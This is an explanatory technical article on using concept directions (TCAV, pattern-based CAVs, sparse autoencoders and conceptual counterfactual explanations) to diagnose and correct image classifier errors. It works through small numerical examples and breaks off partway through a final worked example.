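# Adding and removing concept vectors to diagnose and correct image classifier errors

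## Activations, concept directions and counterfactuals

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as zebra, driveway or pneumothorax. Most classifiers in use are neural networks, which process a picture through a series of arithmetic steps, or layers. An automatic procedure adjusts the parameters of these layers using labelled pictures. Classifiers make mistakes, and engineers can learn very little about why from the millions of numbers inside them. Concept-based methods try to describe those numbers in ordinary words by looking for patterns of internal activity that go with properties people can name, such as stripes, snow or blur. Some of these methods then add or subtract the patterns to find out which changes would correct a wrong answer. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept, by default,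 as any notion that natural language can describe. In pictures, this includes objects and their parts, textures, colours, and qualities of the image itself, such as contrast.

### From image to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers a layer computes for an image, written as one list, are the image's *activation* at that layer. Some layers produce a grid with several channels instead of a list. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) flattens this grid into a list of width × height × channels numbers. A list of m numbers is also a point in m-dimensional space, so two activations have a distance and a direction between them.

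Choosing a layer splits the classifier into two parts. The *encoder* is everything up to that layer and turns the image x into its activation a. The *head* is everything after it and turns a into class scores. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) call these parts the "bottom" and the "top" of the network in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. They cut ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, just before its last layer, so the head is a single linear step that computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. An earlier cut leaves nonlinear layers in the head, which makes its response to a change in the activation harder to predict.

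The split lets anyone with access to the network alter the activation, feed it to the head and see which class comes out, without having to produce an image that would yield the altered activation. Concept-based work still relies on this step. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes a procedure that erases chosen concepts from an image's encoding, passes the result through the head and checks whether the prediction has changed.

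The head's raw score for a class is that class's *logit*, z. Logits can take any value, and the *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one, which people usually treat as probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The *predicted class* is the one with the largest logit. For a misclassified image the quantity to watch is the *logit gap*, the logit of the true class minus the logit of the wrongly predicted class. It is negative for as long as the mistake stands, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two softmax probabilities. (With more than two classes a positive gap is not quite enough, since a third class may have overtaken both.)

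A small example will serve for most of what follows. Abid and colleagues illustrate their method with a zebra that a network takes for an African hunting dog, in part because its stripes are faint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation has only two entries and that for this photograph a = (1, 3). Let the head compute

z(zebra) = 2a₁ + a₂ and z(dog) = 2a₂.

The logits are 5 and 6, the logit gap is −1, and the softmax gives the zebra 27% and the dog 73%.

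### Concepts as directions

Neither entry of the activation has to represent a concept by itself. Suppose instead that stripes correspond to a direction that mixes the two, v = (0.8, 0.6), a vector of length 1. In practice, such a direction comes from example images with and without the concept. *Projecting* the activation on v means multiplying matching entries and adding the results: 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. This number measures how far the activation lies along the stripes direction, but interpreting it requires a reference point. If a projection of 3 separates striped from unstriped photographs, this zebra falls 0.4 short, so by this measure it is slightly on the unstriped side.

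Moving the activation two units along v changes it to (2.6, 4.2) and raises its projection to 4.6. The logits become 9.4 and 8.4, so the predicted class is zebra. If the direction u = (−0.6, 0.8) corresponds to spots, subtracting one unit of u from the original activation also corrects the error. The activation becomes (1.6, 2.2) and the logits 5.4 and 4.4, so the gap is again +1. The arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either edit as an explanation of the error.

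All of this assumes that stripes correspond to a direction, an assumption known as the *linear representation hypothesis*. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who held that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. The idea appeared earlier in language processing, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The survey distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature that a network uses has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and for the image model DINOv2, closeness to central points described handwritten digits better than directions did. The weak version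 is hard to refute because its defenders can reply that any feature without a direction is not among the "some". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. Their best illustration is a network trained on games of Othello. Linear classifiers using its activations could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time, but they reached 99% when the categories were "mine" and "yours". When a concept seems to have no direction, the researcher may therefore have chosen the wrong concept. Most of the evidence in the survey comes from language models, so anyone using concept directions in an image classifier should check them in that classifier rather than rely on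 the hypothesis.

Finding a direction also doesn't guarantee that it is useful for intervention. If a linear rule can separate striped from unstriped activations, information about stripes is present at that layer, but the head may not use it. In the example, a concept lying along (1, 2) would be just as easy to measure as stripes, but adding any amount of it would raise both logits equally and leave the gap at −1. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) adds that even when activations separate cleanly, there may be no consistent direction suited to manipulation. The stronger test is to change the activation along the direction and see whether the output changes, as *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) argues for networks that recognise individual animals.

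### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have had to be different for the outcome to be different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the case of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. On their definition the explanation names some variables, gives the values that they had and the values that would have produced another score, and holds every other variable constant. Ideally it changes as little as possible. To find one, keep the model fixed and search for an input x′ that minimises

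λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance from the original input x. The first term pulls the output towards the target and the second keeps the change small, while λ sets the balance between them. Wachter and colleagues recommend a distance that sums absolute changes, each scaled by how much the variable usually varies, since this tends to leave most variables alone.

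Two of their warnings also apply to concepts. First, the search can return impossible inputs. On a dataset of law students that coded race as 0 or 1, it proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Second, a counterfactual shows only some of the factors a decision depends on, so race may have mattered even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

The method works less well on photographs, where the variables are pixels. The smallest change that flips a classifier is typically a faint disturbance spread over very many pixels, which a person may not notice. Computer security researchers call an image altered this way an *adversarial example*, and Wachter and colleagues concede that it is "a counterfactual by a different name". Kim and colleagues got a network to classify essentially random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an imperceptibly altered photograph of something else as a zebra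 with 99%, but neither image shows what the network takes a zebra to look like.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, require a counterfactual to change the prediction, alter the image only slightly, and look plausible. Adversarial examples often meet the first two requirements but fail the third. Many researchers therefore use a generative model to keep the altered image realistic. This helps, but Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, point out that a realistic image can still flip the class by exploiting some local quirk of the classifier. They also question whether keeping the change small should matter so much. For a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious", a decisive change to the mouth is easier to understand than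 "a faint combination of unrelated pixels" with the same effect. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per counterfactual.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Looking in the mirror*: methods that generate pictures often use additional encoders and generators and neglect the classifier's own feature space. Concept directions avoid this because adding or removing one changes the classifier's own activation. The changes are also named, so a counterfactual for the zebra would be "more stripes" or "fewer spots". However, there is no picture to inspect, and no guarantee that any real photograph would produce the altered activation.

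### TCAV

The best-known early use of concept directions had a more modest purpose. Kim and colleagues named their method Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, a *concept activation vector* being a direction learned from examples of the concept. For an image with activation a, they computed how fast the logit of class k rises when the activation moves a tiny distance along the direction v:

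S = ∇zₖ(a) · v

The *TCAV score* is the fraction of the images of class k for which S is positive. A score near 1 for zebras and stripes means that for nearly all zebra images, moving the activation slightly in the stripes direction would raise the zebra logit. On two widely used networks, the scores confirmed some expectations, such as that red mattered for fire engines, and some suspicions, such as that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron".

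To check the method against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, some of them wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to find out how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores followed these results closely. Fifty people used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a class score, to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

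The score describes a class and cannot, as it stands, correct an individual image. In the zebra example, one unit of stripes raises the zebra logit by 2.2, but it also raises the dog logit by 1.2. TCAV would count stripes as evidence for both classes, but the mistake depends on the difference between the two logits. Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The network often graded level 1 as level 2, and the score showed that at level 1 it was giving weight to a type of aneurysm that belongs to a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight, but TCAV offered no way to do that. Abid and colleagues went further and moved the activation of a single misclassified image by a finite amount, along several concept directions at once, until the prediction was correct.

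### Explaining, correcting, repairing

That step invites a confusion between three aims, which much of the literature runs together.

*Explaining a mistake* means saying what about the image or the training data led to the wrong answer. Abid and colleagues want to do this, and they say they alter predictions to understand a model's limits and biases, not for the sake of the altered prediction.

*Correcting a prediction* means getting the right output for one image. The clearest cases come from concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts and then compute the class from them. In an example from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), a radiologist marks a lesion that the model missed, and the diagnosis may shift from benign to malignant. This kind of correction requires someone who can recognize the model's mistake.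 *DDxBasis* (2026), a method for medical classifiers with a frozen encoder, requires the true class of every image. For each image, it finds the axis with the most evidence against the true class and replaces that evidence with the average for the true class. This raised balanced accuracy on skin images from 82.3% to 94.8%. The gain is quite informative about where the errors lie, but the method can't be used on a patient without a diagnosis.

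*Repairing a model* means changing it so that it does better on unseen images. The same work on concept bottlenecks does this by having experts remove misleading concepts and then retraining. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) describes model editing as changing a network's behaviour on a stated target while leaving the rest intact. A correction to one image never has to meet that second requirement.

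Problems arise when success at one aim is treated as success at another. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) edits concepts until the label matches the target, and presents the edits as a counterfactual explanation, an intervention and a debugging tool. After raising certain concept scores corrected a prediction to "male", *Concept-SAE* (2025) made the stronger claim that its method both identifies the cause of errors and repairs predictions. The edit did correct the prediction, but a successful correction alone doesn't establish the cause of an error, because adding stripes and removing spots each corrected the misclassified zebra equally well. The correction also leaves the network just as likely to make the same kind of mistake again.

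Adding a concept and removing it may also differ in effect, because an image contains a limited amount of the concept to remove, and because a head with nonlinear layers may not respond to opposite steps with opposite changes. In one scene from *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), removing the road left the predicted class at "driveway", and the prediction changed to an apartment building only when a building was added in the road's place.

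## How a concept direction is found, and which direction to move along

The zebra example assumed a known stripes direction. In a real network, researchers have to estimate it from labelled images, text, or the activations alone. An estimated direction can detect stripes in photographs very accurately and still be a poor guide to how the activation would change if the animal had more stripes.

### Example images and a linear classifier

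Kim and colleagues compute a CAV from two sets of images. For stripes, one set shows striped things and the other is a random selection. The encoder turns each image into an activation a, and a linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier computes h · a + b, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and labels the image striped if the result is positive. The points where the result is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets (a line, if the activation has two entries). The CAV is the weight vector h, which is perpendicular to this boundary and is therefore called its *normal*.

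Most researchers fit the boundary with a support vector machine (SVM), which makes the margin between the two sets as wide as possible. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) write in *Explaining Explainability* that these linear classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate.

A CAV's accuracy also depends on which images are used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained CAVs for clinical features of skin lesions, such as irregular streaks, using 70 images per concept. With random images for comparison, accuracy was only 50 to 65%, where guessing gives 50%. It rose to 60 to 75% when the comparison images were ones that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. CAVs for rulers and dark corners, which are visually much simpler, reached 80 to 90%. Adding "irregular streaks" to an activation may therefore use a far less reliable direction than adding "ruler", although both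 appear in the explanation as plain words.

### Directions from text

Collecting example images for every concept is slow. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, makes this unnecessary because its image and text encoders produce vectors in the same space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) put a concept's name into standard phrases, such as "a photo of …", encode each phrase, and average the results. This gives a concept vector without example images, but the vector lies in CLIP's space, not the classifier's.

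To connect the two spaces, they run the same images through both networks and fit a matrix W and a constant vector c that minimise the average of

‖Wᵀa(x) + c − e(x)‖²

where a(x) is the classifier's activation for image x and e(x) is CLIP's vector for the same image. They allow only a linear map with a constant because a more flexible one might change the meaning of what it translates. On a dataset with labelled attributes, similarity to the text-derived vectors predicted the attributes with an area under the ROC curve of 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The method is still in use: *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) fits the same map in order to describe a classifier's features in words.

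This map goes from the classifier's space to CLIP's, which is enough to measure a concept. Adding a concept requires a map from CLIP's space to the classifier's. Moayeri and colleagues found this reverse map less effective, possibly because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most of the classifiers they studied. Methods that edit activations still need it. One such method is CounTEX, which looks for the weighted sum of text-derived directions that corrects the classifier's prediction for one image. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* also learns separate maps to and from CLIP's space.

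CLIP's text vectors and image vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the *modality gap*. Adding the text vector for "stripes" to an image's vector therefore moves it towards the text region as well as towards stripes. Subtracting the text vector for "a horse" from the one for "a striped horse" should cancel much of what text vectors have in common.

### Directions without labels

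A *sparse autoencoder* finds directions without anyone naming concepts in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few items in a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form:

f = ReLU(E(a − d) + b)

â = Df + d

The matrix E and the constants b and d turn the activation a into a list of feature values f, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The matrix D turns these values back into an approximate activation â. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the feature values, which keeps most of them at zero. One such autoencoder has 24,576 features. Each feature has its own column of D, and these columns are the dictionary of directions.

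A person still has to name the features, usually by looking at the image patches that activate each one most, and can get a name wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP's image encoder that responded to Brazilian scenes and flags, and looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a network trained without text. The closest candidate responded to their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most in a large general collection were of lamps.

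To edit an activation a, the method computes its feature values f and reconstruction â, records the error a − â, changes one feature value, rebuilds the activation, and adds the error back. Because the rebuilding step is linear, raising feature j by δ moves the activation by exactly δ times column j of D, and the part the autoencoder failed to capture stays the same. Changing features for bird markings this way changed the predicted species. The autoencoder thus has two vectors for each concept, a row of E that measures it and a column of D that changes it, and they need not be parallel.

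### The direction that detects and the direction that changes

A linear classifier has only one vector, and most methods use it both to detect a concept and to add or remove it. Suppose that stripes raise only the first entry of a two-entry activation, by 1, while brightness raises both. A high first entry could then mean stripes or a bright photograph. Subtracting part of the second entry cancels much of the brightness and makes the measurement more reliable, so a good detector of stripes gives the second entry a negative weight. Adding the detector's vector to an activation would therefore lower the second entry, even though stripes have no effect on it.

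Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, in an early version of *Navigating Neural Space*, work out how far the normal tilts. In their example the concept adds (1, 0) to the activation. Each entry also has independent noise of variance σ², and a shared noise of variance 1 acts along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). Among all vectors of the form (1, w), the one that gives the least noisy measurement has

w = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

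If the shared noise affects both entries equally (τ = 45°) and σ² is 0.125, w is −0.8. The vector (1, −0.8) lies 39 degrees away from the direction in which stripes change the activation. It detects stripes more accurately than (1, 0) does. With equal numbers of striped and unstriped images and a threshold halfway between the two groups, it classifies 85% of images correctly, compared with 74% for (1, 0).

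The direction (1, −0.8) is worse to move along because it lowers the second entry as well as raising the first. The head in the zebra example had a logit gap of 2a₁ − a₂. Real stripes raise a₁ by 1, which increases the gap by 2, but a step of (1, −0.8) increases it by 2.8. Removing stripes along this direction lowers the gap by 2.8 instead of 2. Closing the zebra's gap of −1 takes 0.5 units of stripes, but a calculation with this direction would give only 0.36.

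The remedy is to turn the fitting problem round. Let tᵢ be 1 if image i has the concept and 0 if it does not. One common way to compute the classifier normal, ridge regression, chooses h and b to minimise

Σᵢ (tᵢ − h · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖h‖²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The *pattern-based CAV*, which Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) propose in the final version of *Navigating Neural Space*, instead minimises

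Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − tᵢh − b‖²

with b now a vector. The first formula predicts the label from the activation, and the second predicts the activation from the label. The solution of the second is

h = cov(a, t) / var(t)

and with yes-or-no labels this is simply the average activation of the images with the concept minus the average of those without it. In the brightness example it comes out at (1, 0), apart from sampling error, because brightness is the same on average in both groups. Stefan Haufe and colleagues had made the same point about linear models of brain recordings in 2014.

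The normal also depends on the units of the activations. Multiplying one entry of every activation by 1,000 multiplies that entry by 1,000 in both the change due to the concept and the difference of averages. But it divides the weight that unpenalised logistic regression gives the entry by 1,000, so the normal turns away from the direction of the concept's change.

Text-derived directions raise the same problem. The similarity between a text vector q and a translated activation is q · (Wᵀa + c), which equals (Wq) · a plus a constant (ignoring the rescaling of vectors to equal length). Wq is a vector for measuring the concept, so it has the weaknesses of a classifier normal, even though it lies in the classifier's own space and could be added without a reverse map. The direction to add should come from the reverse map, which predicts activations from CLIP vectors and which Moayeri and colleagues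 found harder to fit.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Pahde and colleagues tested both kinds of CAV on images where they could insert or change the concept themselves. They stamped a date and time on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions. In a set of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. They also generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes. Each class was defined by one part, such as a particular wing, and all other parts were random. For each image x they could then compute the actual change in the activation, a(x with the concept) − a(x without it), and compare it with the CAV.

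The pattern-based CAV was closer than the SVM normal to the actual change in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, and on all three datasets. The SVM normal was better at separating images with the concept from those without it, as the theory predicts. The first comparison somewhat favours the pattern-based CAV, because the average of the actual changes is a difference of two averages, just as the pattern-based CAV is.

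The error can affect conclusions about what a network uses. In a two-dimensional test, Pahde and colleagues built a classifier whose output did not depend on the concept. The sensitivity computed with the SVM normal was positive or negative depending on the angle of the noise, while the sensitivity computed with the pattern-based CAV was always zero. With the artificial birds, where the network has to use the defining part, the pattern-based CAV gave the strongest possible TCAV result for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, and the normals gave weaker results. For ResNet18, they all gave the strongest possible result.

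The directions were also used to repair networks that had come to rely on the timestamp or the brightness. The network is trained further with a penalty on the square of its sensitivity to the concept direction, so if the direction is wrong, the penalty reduces sensitivity to something other than the concept. The table gives accuracy on test images that all contain the timestamp or the added brightness. "Best normal" is the highest result among four kinds of linear classifier.

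| Network | Concept | Before repair | Best normal | Pattern-based CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Timestamp | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 48% | 55% | 59% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 55% | 67% | 72% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Vision Transformer | Timestamp | 67% | 72% | 73% |
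| Vision Transformer | Brightness | 38% | 62% | 61% |

The large gain is for VGG16 with the timestamp, and it came with a drop in accuracy on clean images from 82% to 80%. In the other cases, the advantage is at most a few points. For band-aids, which occur naturally in the skin images, VGG16 rose from 75% to 79% with the pattern-based CAV and to 78% with the best normal. The other three networks in the table hardly changed.

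In the early version of the paper, the pattern-based CAV did worse than logistic regression on the brightness task with ResNet18, reaching 67% against 74%. Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have been correlated with the brightness direction. The method's main weakness is that it also picks up properties that tend to accompany the concept, because subtracting the averages cancels only noise that has the same average in both groups. If the striped animals in the example images stand on grass more often than the others, the difference of averages includes a grass component. A linear classifier can give grass no weight if stripes alone are enough to separate the two sets.

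The normal remains the better choice for deciding whether an image contains a concept, and Pahde and colleagues don't recommend dropping it. This is a reason to use different vectors for the two steps in a method that first measures a concept and then changes it.

### Learning both directions together

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* builds this into the method and learns two vectors for each concept, without labels. The *decoding direction* w measures the concept, and the *encoding direction* s is the one along which the activation changes when the amount of the concept changes. (The encoding direction has nothing specifically to do with the classifier's encoder.) The method works on *patches*, the positions in a convolutional layer, each of which has its own activation:

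x = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + distractors + constant

Here αᵢ is the amount of concept i in the patch, and the distractors are variation unrelated to any concept. The product wᵢ · x equals αᵢ, up to a constant, if wᵢ · sᵢ = 1 and wᵢ is perpendicular to the distractors and to the encoding directions of all other concepts. Without independent noise, the brightness example would have s = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1).

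The decoding directions come from a form of clustering. Each direction, together with a threshold, acts as a detector that assigns every patch a value between 0 and 1. Training favours detectors that assign each patch to few concepts, give values close to 0 or 1, and leave a wide margin at the decision boundary. It also penalises detectors that respond to almost no patches or to too many. Finally, training shifts the patches of an image to a point on every detector's decision boundary, and rewards directions for which the class probabilities from the classifier's head are then as uncertain as possible. This favours concepts that affect the prediction.

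For the encoding direction, the method uses almost the same formula as the pattern-based CAV, with the measured amount z = w · x in place of the yes-or-no label:

s = cov(x, z) / var(z)

The important difference is that this method uses only patches where the detector finds the concept. A patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so comparing car patches with all the others would mix "less tree" into the car direction. If the amounts of the two concepts are independent among the car patches, using only those patches avoids this. A penalty also pushes each decoding direction to be perpendicular to the encoding directions of other concepts. If this succeeds, adding one concept doesn't change the measured amounts of the others, which makes the pairs of directions attractive for interventions.

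To test whether the method could recover known directions, its developers generated activations from the equation above, with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. Each synthetic image had two patches with different concepts, and each of the three classes corresponded to one pair of concepts, with 1,000 images per class. A small network trained on these data classified 96% of test images correctly. The learned detectors matched the true concepts perfectly, and the encoding directions lined up with the true ones. The root-mean-square error in the measured amounts was 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 5. Without the perpendicularity penalty, this error rose to 0.31 and the encoding directions were less accurate. Because the data were generated to satisfy the method's assumptions, the test shows that the estimation works when concepts are linear and distractors independent, but not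 whether those conditions hold in a real network.

For real networks the true directions are unknown, so the paper uses an indirect check. An optimisation procedure changes the pixels of images that contain a concept to raise the detector's response, and a line fitted to the resulting activations shows which way they move. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with this line (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). That is far closer than chance in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. However, at a similarity of 0.7, about half of a step's squared length is perpendicular to the line. The images are also artificial, so the activations may not move as they would for real photographs with more of the concept.

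### One layer, one position, one concept?

Even a well-estimated direction belongs to the layer where researchers found it. Nicolson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether a concept vector v₁ at one layer could have the same effect as a vector v₂ at a later one. If g is the part of the network between the two layers, this requires

g(a + v₁) = g(a) + v₂

for every activation a. They proved that this can hold only if g is a linear function plus a function that repeats itself exactly every time its input moves by v₁. Nobody would expect a trained network to have that form by accident. For stripes in ResNet50, even a v₂ that they optimised to fit the equation left an error, although ordinary CAVs did better than random vectors.

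Nicolson and colleagues then checked how often TCAV results from different layers contradict each other. Their score is 1 if all layers agree on whether a concept counts for or against a class, and 0 if the layers are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 on Elements, a set of artificial images they designed for the purpose, and 0.87 for ResNet50 on ordinary photographs. But 23% of the scores on Elements and 14% on photographs were 0.5 or lower, and in those cases at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Adding or removing a concept vector may therefore correct an image's classification at one layer but not at another. They recommend computing CAVs at several layers.

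The second property they examined is position. In a convolutional layer, both the activation and the CAV have separate entries for each part of the image. If the stripes in the example images are always on the left, the CAV is large in the entries for the left side and close to zero elsewhere. Adding it puts stripes on the left only, and removing it leaves any stripes on the right untouched. This problem can be detected by measuring the CAV's length at each position. It doesn't occur in a layer that has already averaged over positions, such as the one Abid and colleagues used in ResNet18.

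The third property, *entanglement*, causes the most trouble for corrections. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements images, which contain coloured and textured shapes. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the CAVs were slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were almost interchangeable.

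In the middle version, the class "striped triangle" doesn't depend on colour, and the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, yet TCAV gave "red" a high score. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably did not use red and that the score came from the triangle component of the red CAV. Adding "red" to a misclassified image therefore also adds some triangle, and removing "red" removes some. If adding "red" makes the prediction correct, red is the wrong explanation. They also found that the CAV for red pointed away from blue and green. This makes sense for a single object, but adding red to a scene would also remove some blue, even if the scene contains a blue object.

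Later work has tried to separate such concepts. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their CAVs are similar. It adjusts the CAVs with a penalty that pushes them towards being perpendicular while keeping each one pointed at its concept. With the adjusted directions, a generative model could insert one concept without the other, and removing an unwanted concept from a classifier had less effect on correlated ones. However, the true directions may not be perpendicular. They generally were not in the synthetic data for encoding-decoding pairs. The encoding-decoding method recovered them because it only requires the decoding direction of one concept to be perpendicular to the encoding direction of another.

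*ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that pattern-based CAVs, perpendicular CAVs and recommendations like those of Nicolson and colleagues each treat one symptom of the same problem. It attributes the problem to analysing one concept at a time, which makes the estimate for a concept include the contributions of others that occur with it. Analysing several concepts jointly should help, but only if the concepts sometimes appear separately in the example images. To tell beards from neckties, for instance, the example set needs images of each without the other.

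## A weighted sum of concepts that corrects one image

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou call their method for correcting the prediction for a single image *conceptual counterfactual explanations*, or CCE. It gives a signed weight to each direction in a *concept bank*, the set of concepts available for the explanation, and needs only the bank, the network, the image and the image's true class. In their conference slides, Abid and colleagues set three requirements for the weights. They should change the prediction, which a loss function encourages. They should not describe an impossible change, such as removing water from a picture that has none, so the method limits each weight. They should also involve few concepts, so the method penalizes the weights.

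### The concept bank and its units

The general-purpose bank started with 170 concepts, many adapted from BRODEN, a public collection of labelled visual concepts. The concepts include objects such as mirrors, settings such as snow, textures such as stripes, and qualities of the whole image such as blurriness. Each concept's direction comes from an SVM trained on about 100 images with the concept and about 100 without it. Abid and colleagues dropped any concept whose SVM classified fewer than 70% of held-out images correctly, which left 168. Once the directions are computed, explaining an image takes less than 0.3 seconds on a single processor.

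Specialised tasks need additional concepts, some of which are easy to make. To explain errors on skin photographs, Abid and colleagues made examples of blur, brightness and contrast with a program that corrupts images, and examples of "zoom" by cropping pictures to a quarter of their height and width. They used 25 pairs of images for most of these concepts and 10 for "skin hair".

Let v be the SVM's normal, scaled to length 1, and let b be its constant, scaled to match. The *margin* of an activation a is its signed distance from the SVM's boundary, positive on the side with the concept:

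m = v · a + b

Margins vary between concepts, so a step of fixed length could be very small for one concept and very large for another. CCE therefore multiplies each direction by d_max, the largest margin observed for that concept. A weight of 1 then moves the activation by the distance from the boundary to the most extreme example.

### The loss

With one weight wᵢ for each concept, the edited activation is

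a′ = a + Σᵢ wᵢ d_max,ᵢ vᵢ

and CCE chooses the weights that minimise

CE(y, head(a′)) + α Σᵢ |wᵢ| + β √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)

within the limits derived below. CE is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives the true class y. It falls as that probability rises, and it continues to fall after the prediction has become correct.

The other two terms are the L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 penalty increases by the same amount for every unit of weight, whichever concept it goes to, so a concept that does little for the prediction gets no weight. The L2 penalty is lower when several concepts share a given total weight than when one concept carries it alone, so it works against the L1 penalty when two concepts are nearly equally effective.

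### Deriving the validity bounds

Suppose that CCE changes only one concept. Since v has length 1, adding w units of the scaled direction changes the margin to

m′ = v · (a + w d_max v) + b = m + w d_max

The edited activation should not show more of the concept than any observed image, so m′ must be at most d_max. It should not show less than any observed image either, so m′ must be at least d_min, the smallest margin observed. Solving for w gives

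(d_min − m) / d_max ≤ w ≤ (d_max − m) / d_max

The slides add the rule that CCE can't add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent. The lower limit is therefore 0 if m is negative, and the upper limit is 0 if m is positive. This means CCE can change each concept in the bank in only one direction for a given image.

The preprint by Abid and colleagues gives the lower limit with d_min in the denominator instead of d_max, which is probably a misprint. The smallest margin, d_min, is normally negative because some of the example images lack the concept. When a concept is present, d_min − m is also negative, so dividing it by d_min gives a positive lower limit. CCE would then have to add the concept, which the sign rule forbids. The concept bank released for ResNet18 includes the margin statistics, so users can compute the limits from the derivation above and compare them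 with what the code does.

Abid and colleagues show why limits are needed, using a network whose training pictures of dogs had either water or a bed in them. A simpler version of the method without limits attributed the network's mistakes on other pictures of dogs to the absence of both water and a bed, even for a picture of a dog standing in water, where "add water" makes no sense as an explanation. With the limits, the score for water dropped on that picture, and the score for bed dropped on a picture that already had a bed.

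The limits depend on the SVM correctly classifying whether the concept is present. The 70% threshold admits concepts whose SVM misclassifies up to 30% of held-out images. When the SVM misclassifies an image, the limits allow CCE only to add a concept that is already present or remove one that is absent. The limits also change abruptly at the SVM's decision boundary. If d_max is 1, CCE can add up to 1.01 units at a margin of −0.01 but nothing at a margin of +0.01. For the zebra with faint stripes that Abid and colleagues use to introduce their method, CCE can therefore attribute the error to faint stripes only if they are so faint that the SVM classifies stripes as absent.

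Separate limits also don't guarantee that the combined edit is realistic. If two concepts each have a d_max of 1 and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each unit of one also adds half a unit of the other. If both margins start at −0.3 and both weights reach their upper limit of 1.3, each margin ends at 1.65, although neither concept had a margin above 1 in any observed image.

### A worked example

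The zebra from the first section had no margins, so this example uses a new photograph and new invented numbers. Let the activation be a = (0.2, 0.9), and let the head compute

z(zebra) = 3a₁ and z(dog) = a₁ + 2a₂.

The logits are 0.6 and 2.0. The logit gap is −1.4, and the zebra's probability is 20%. The bank contains two concepts.

| | Stripes | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Direction v | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
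| Constant b | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| d_max | 1 | 1.2 |
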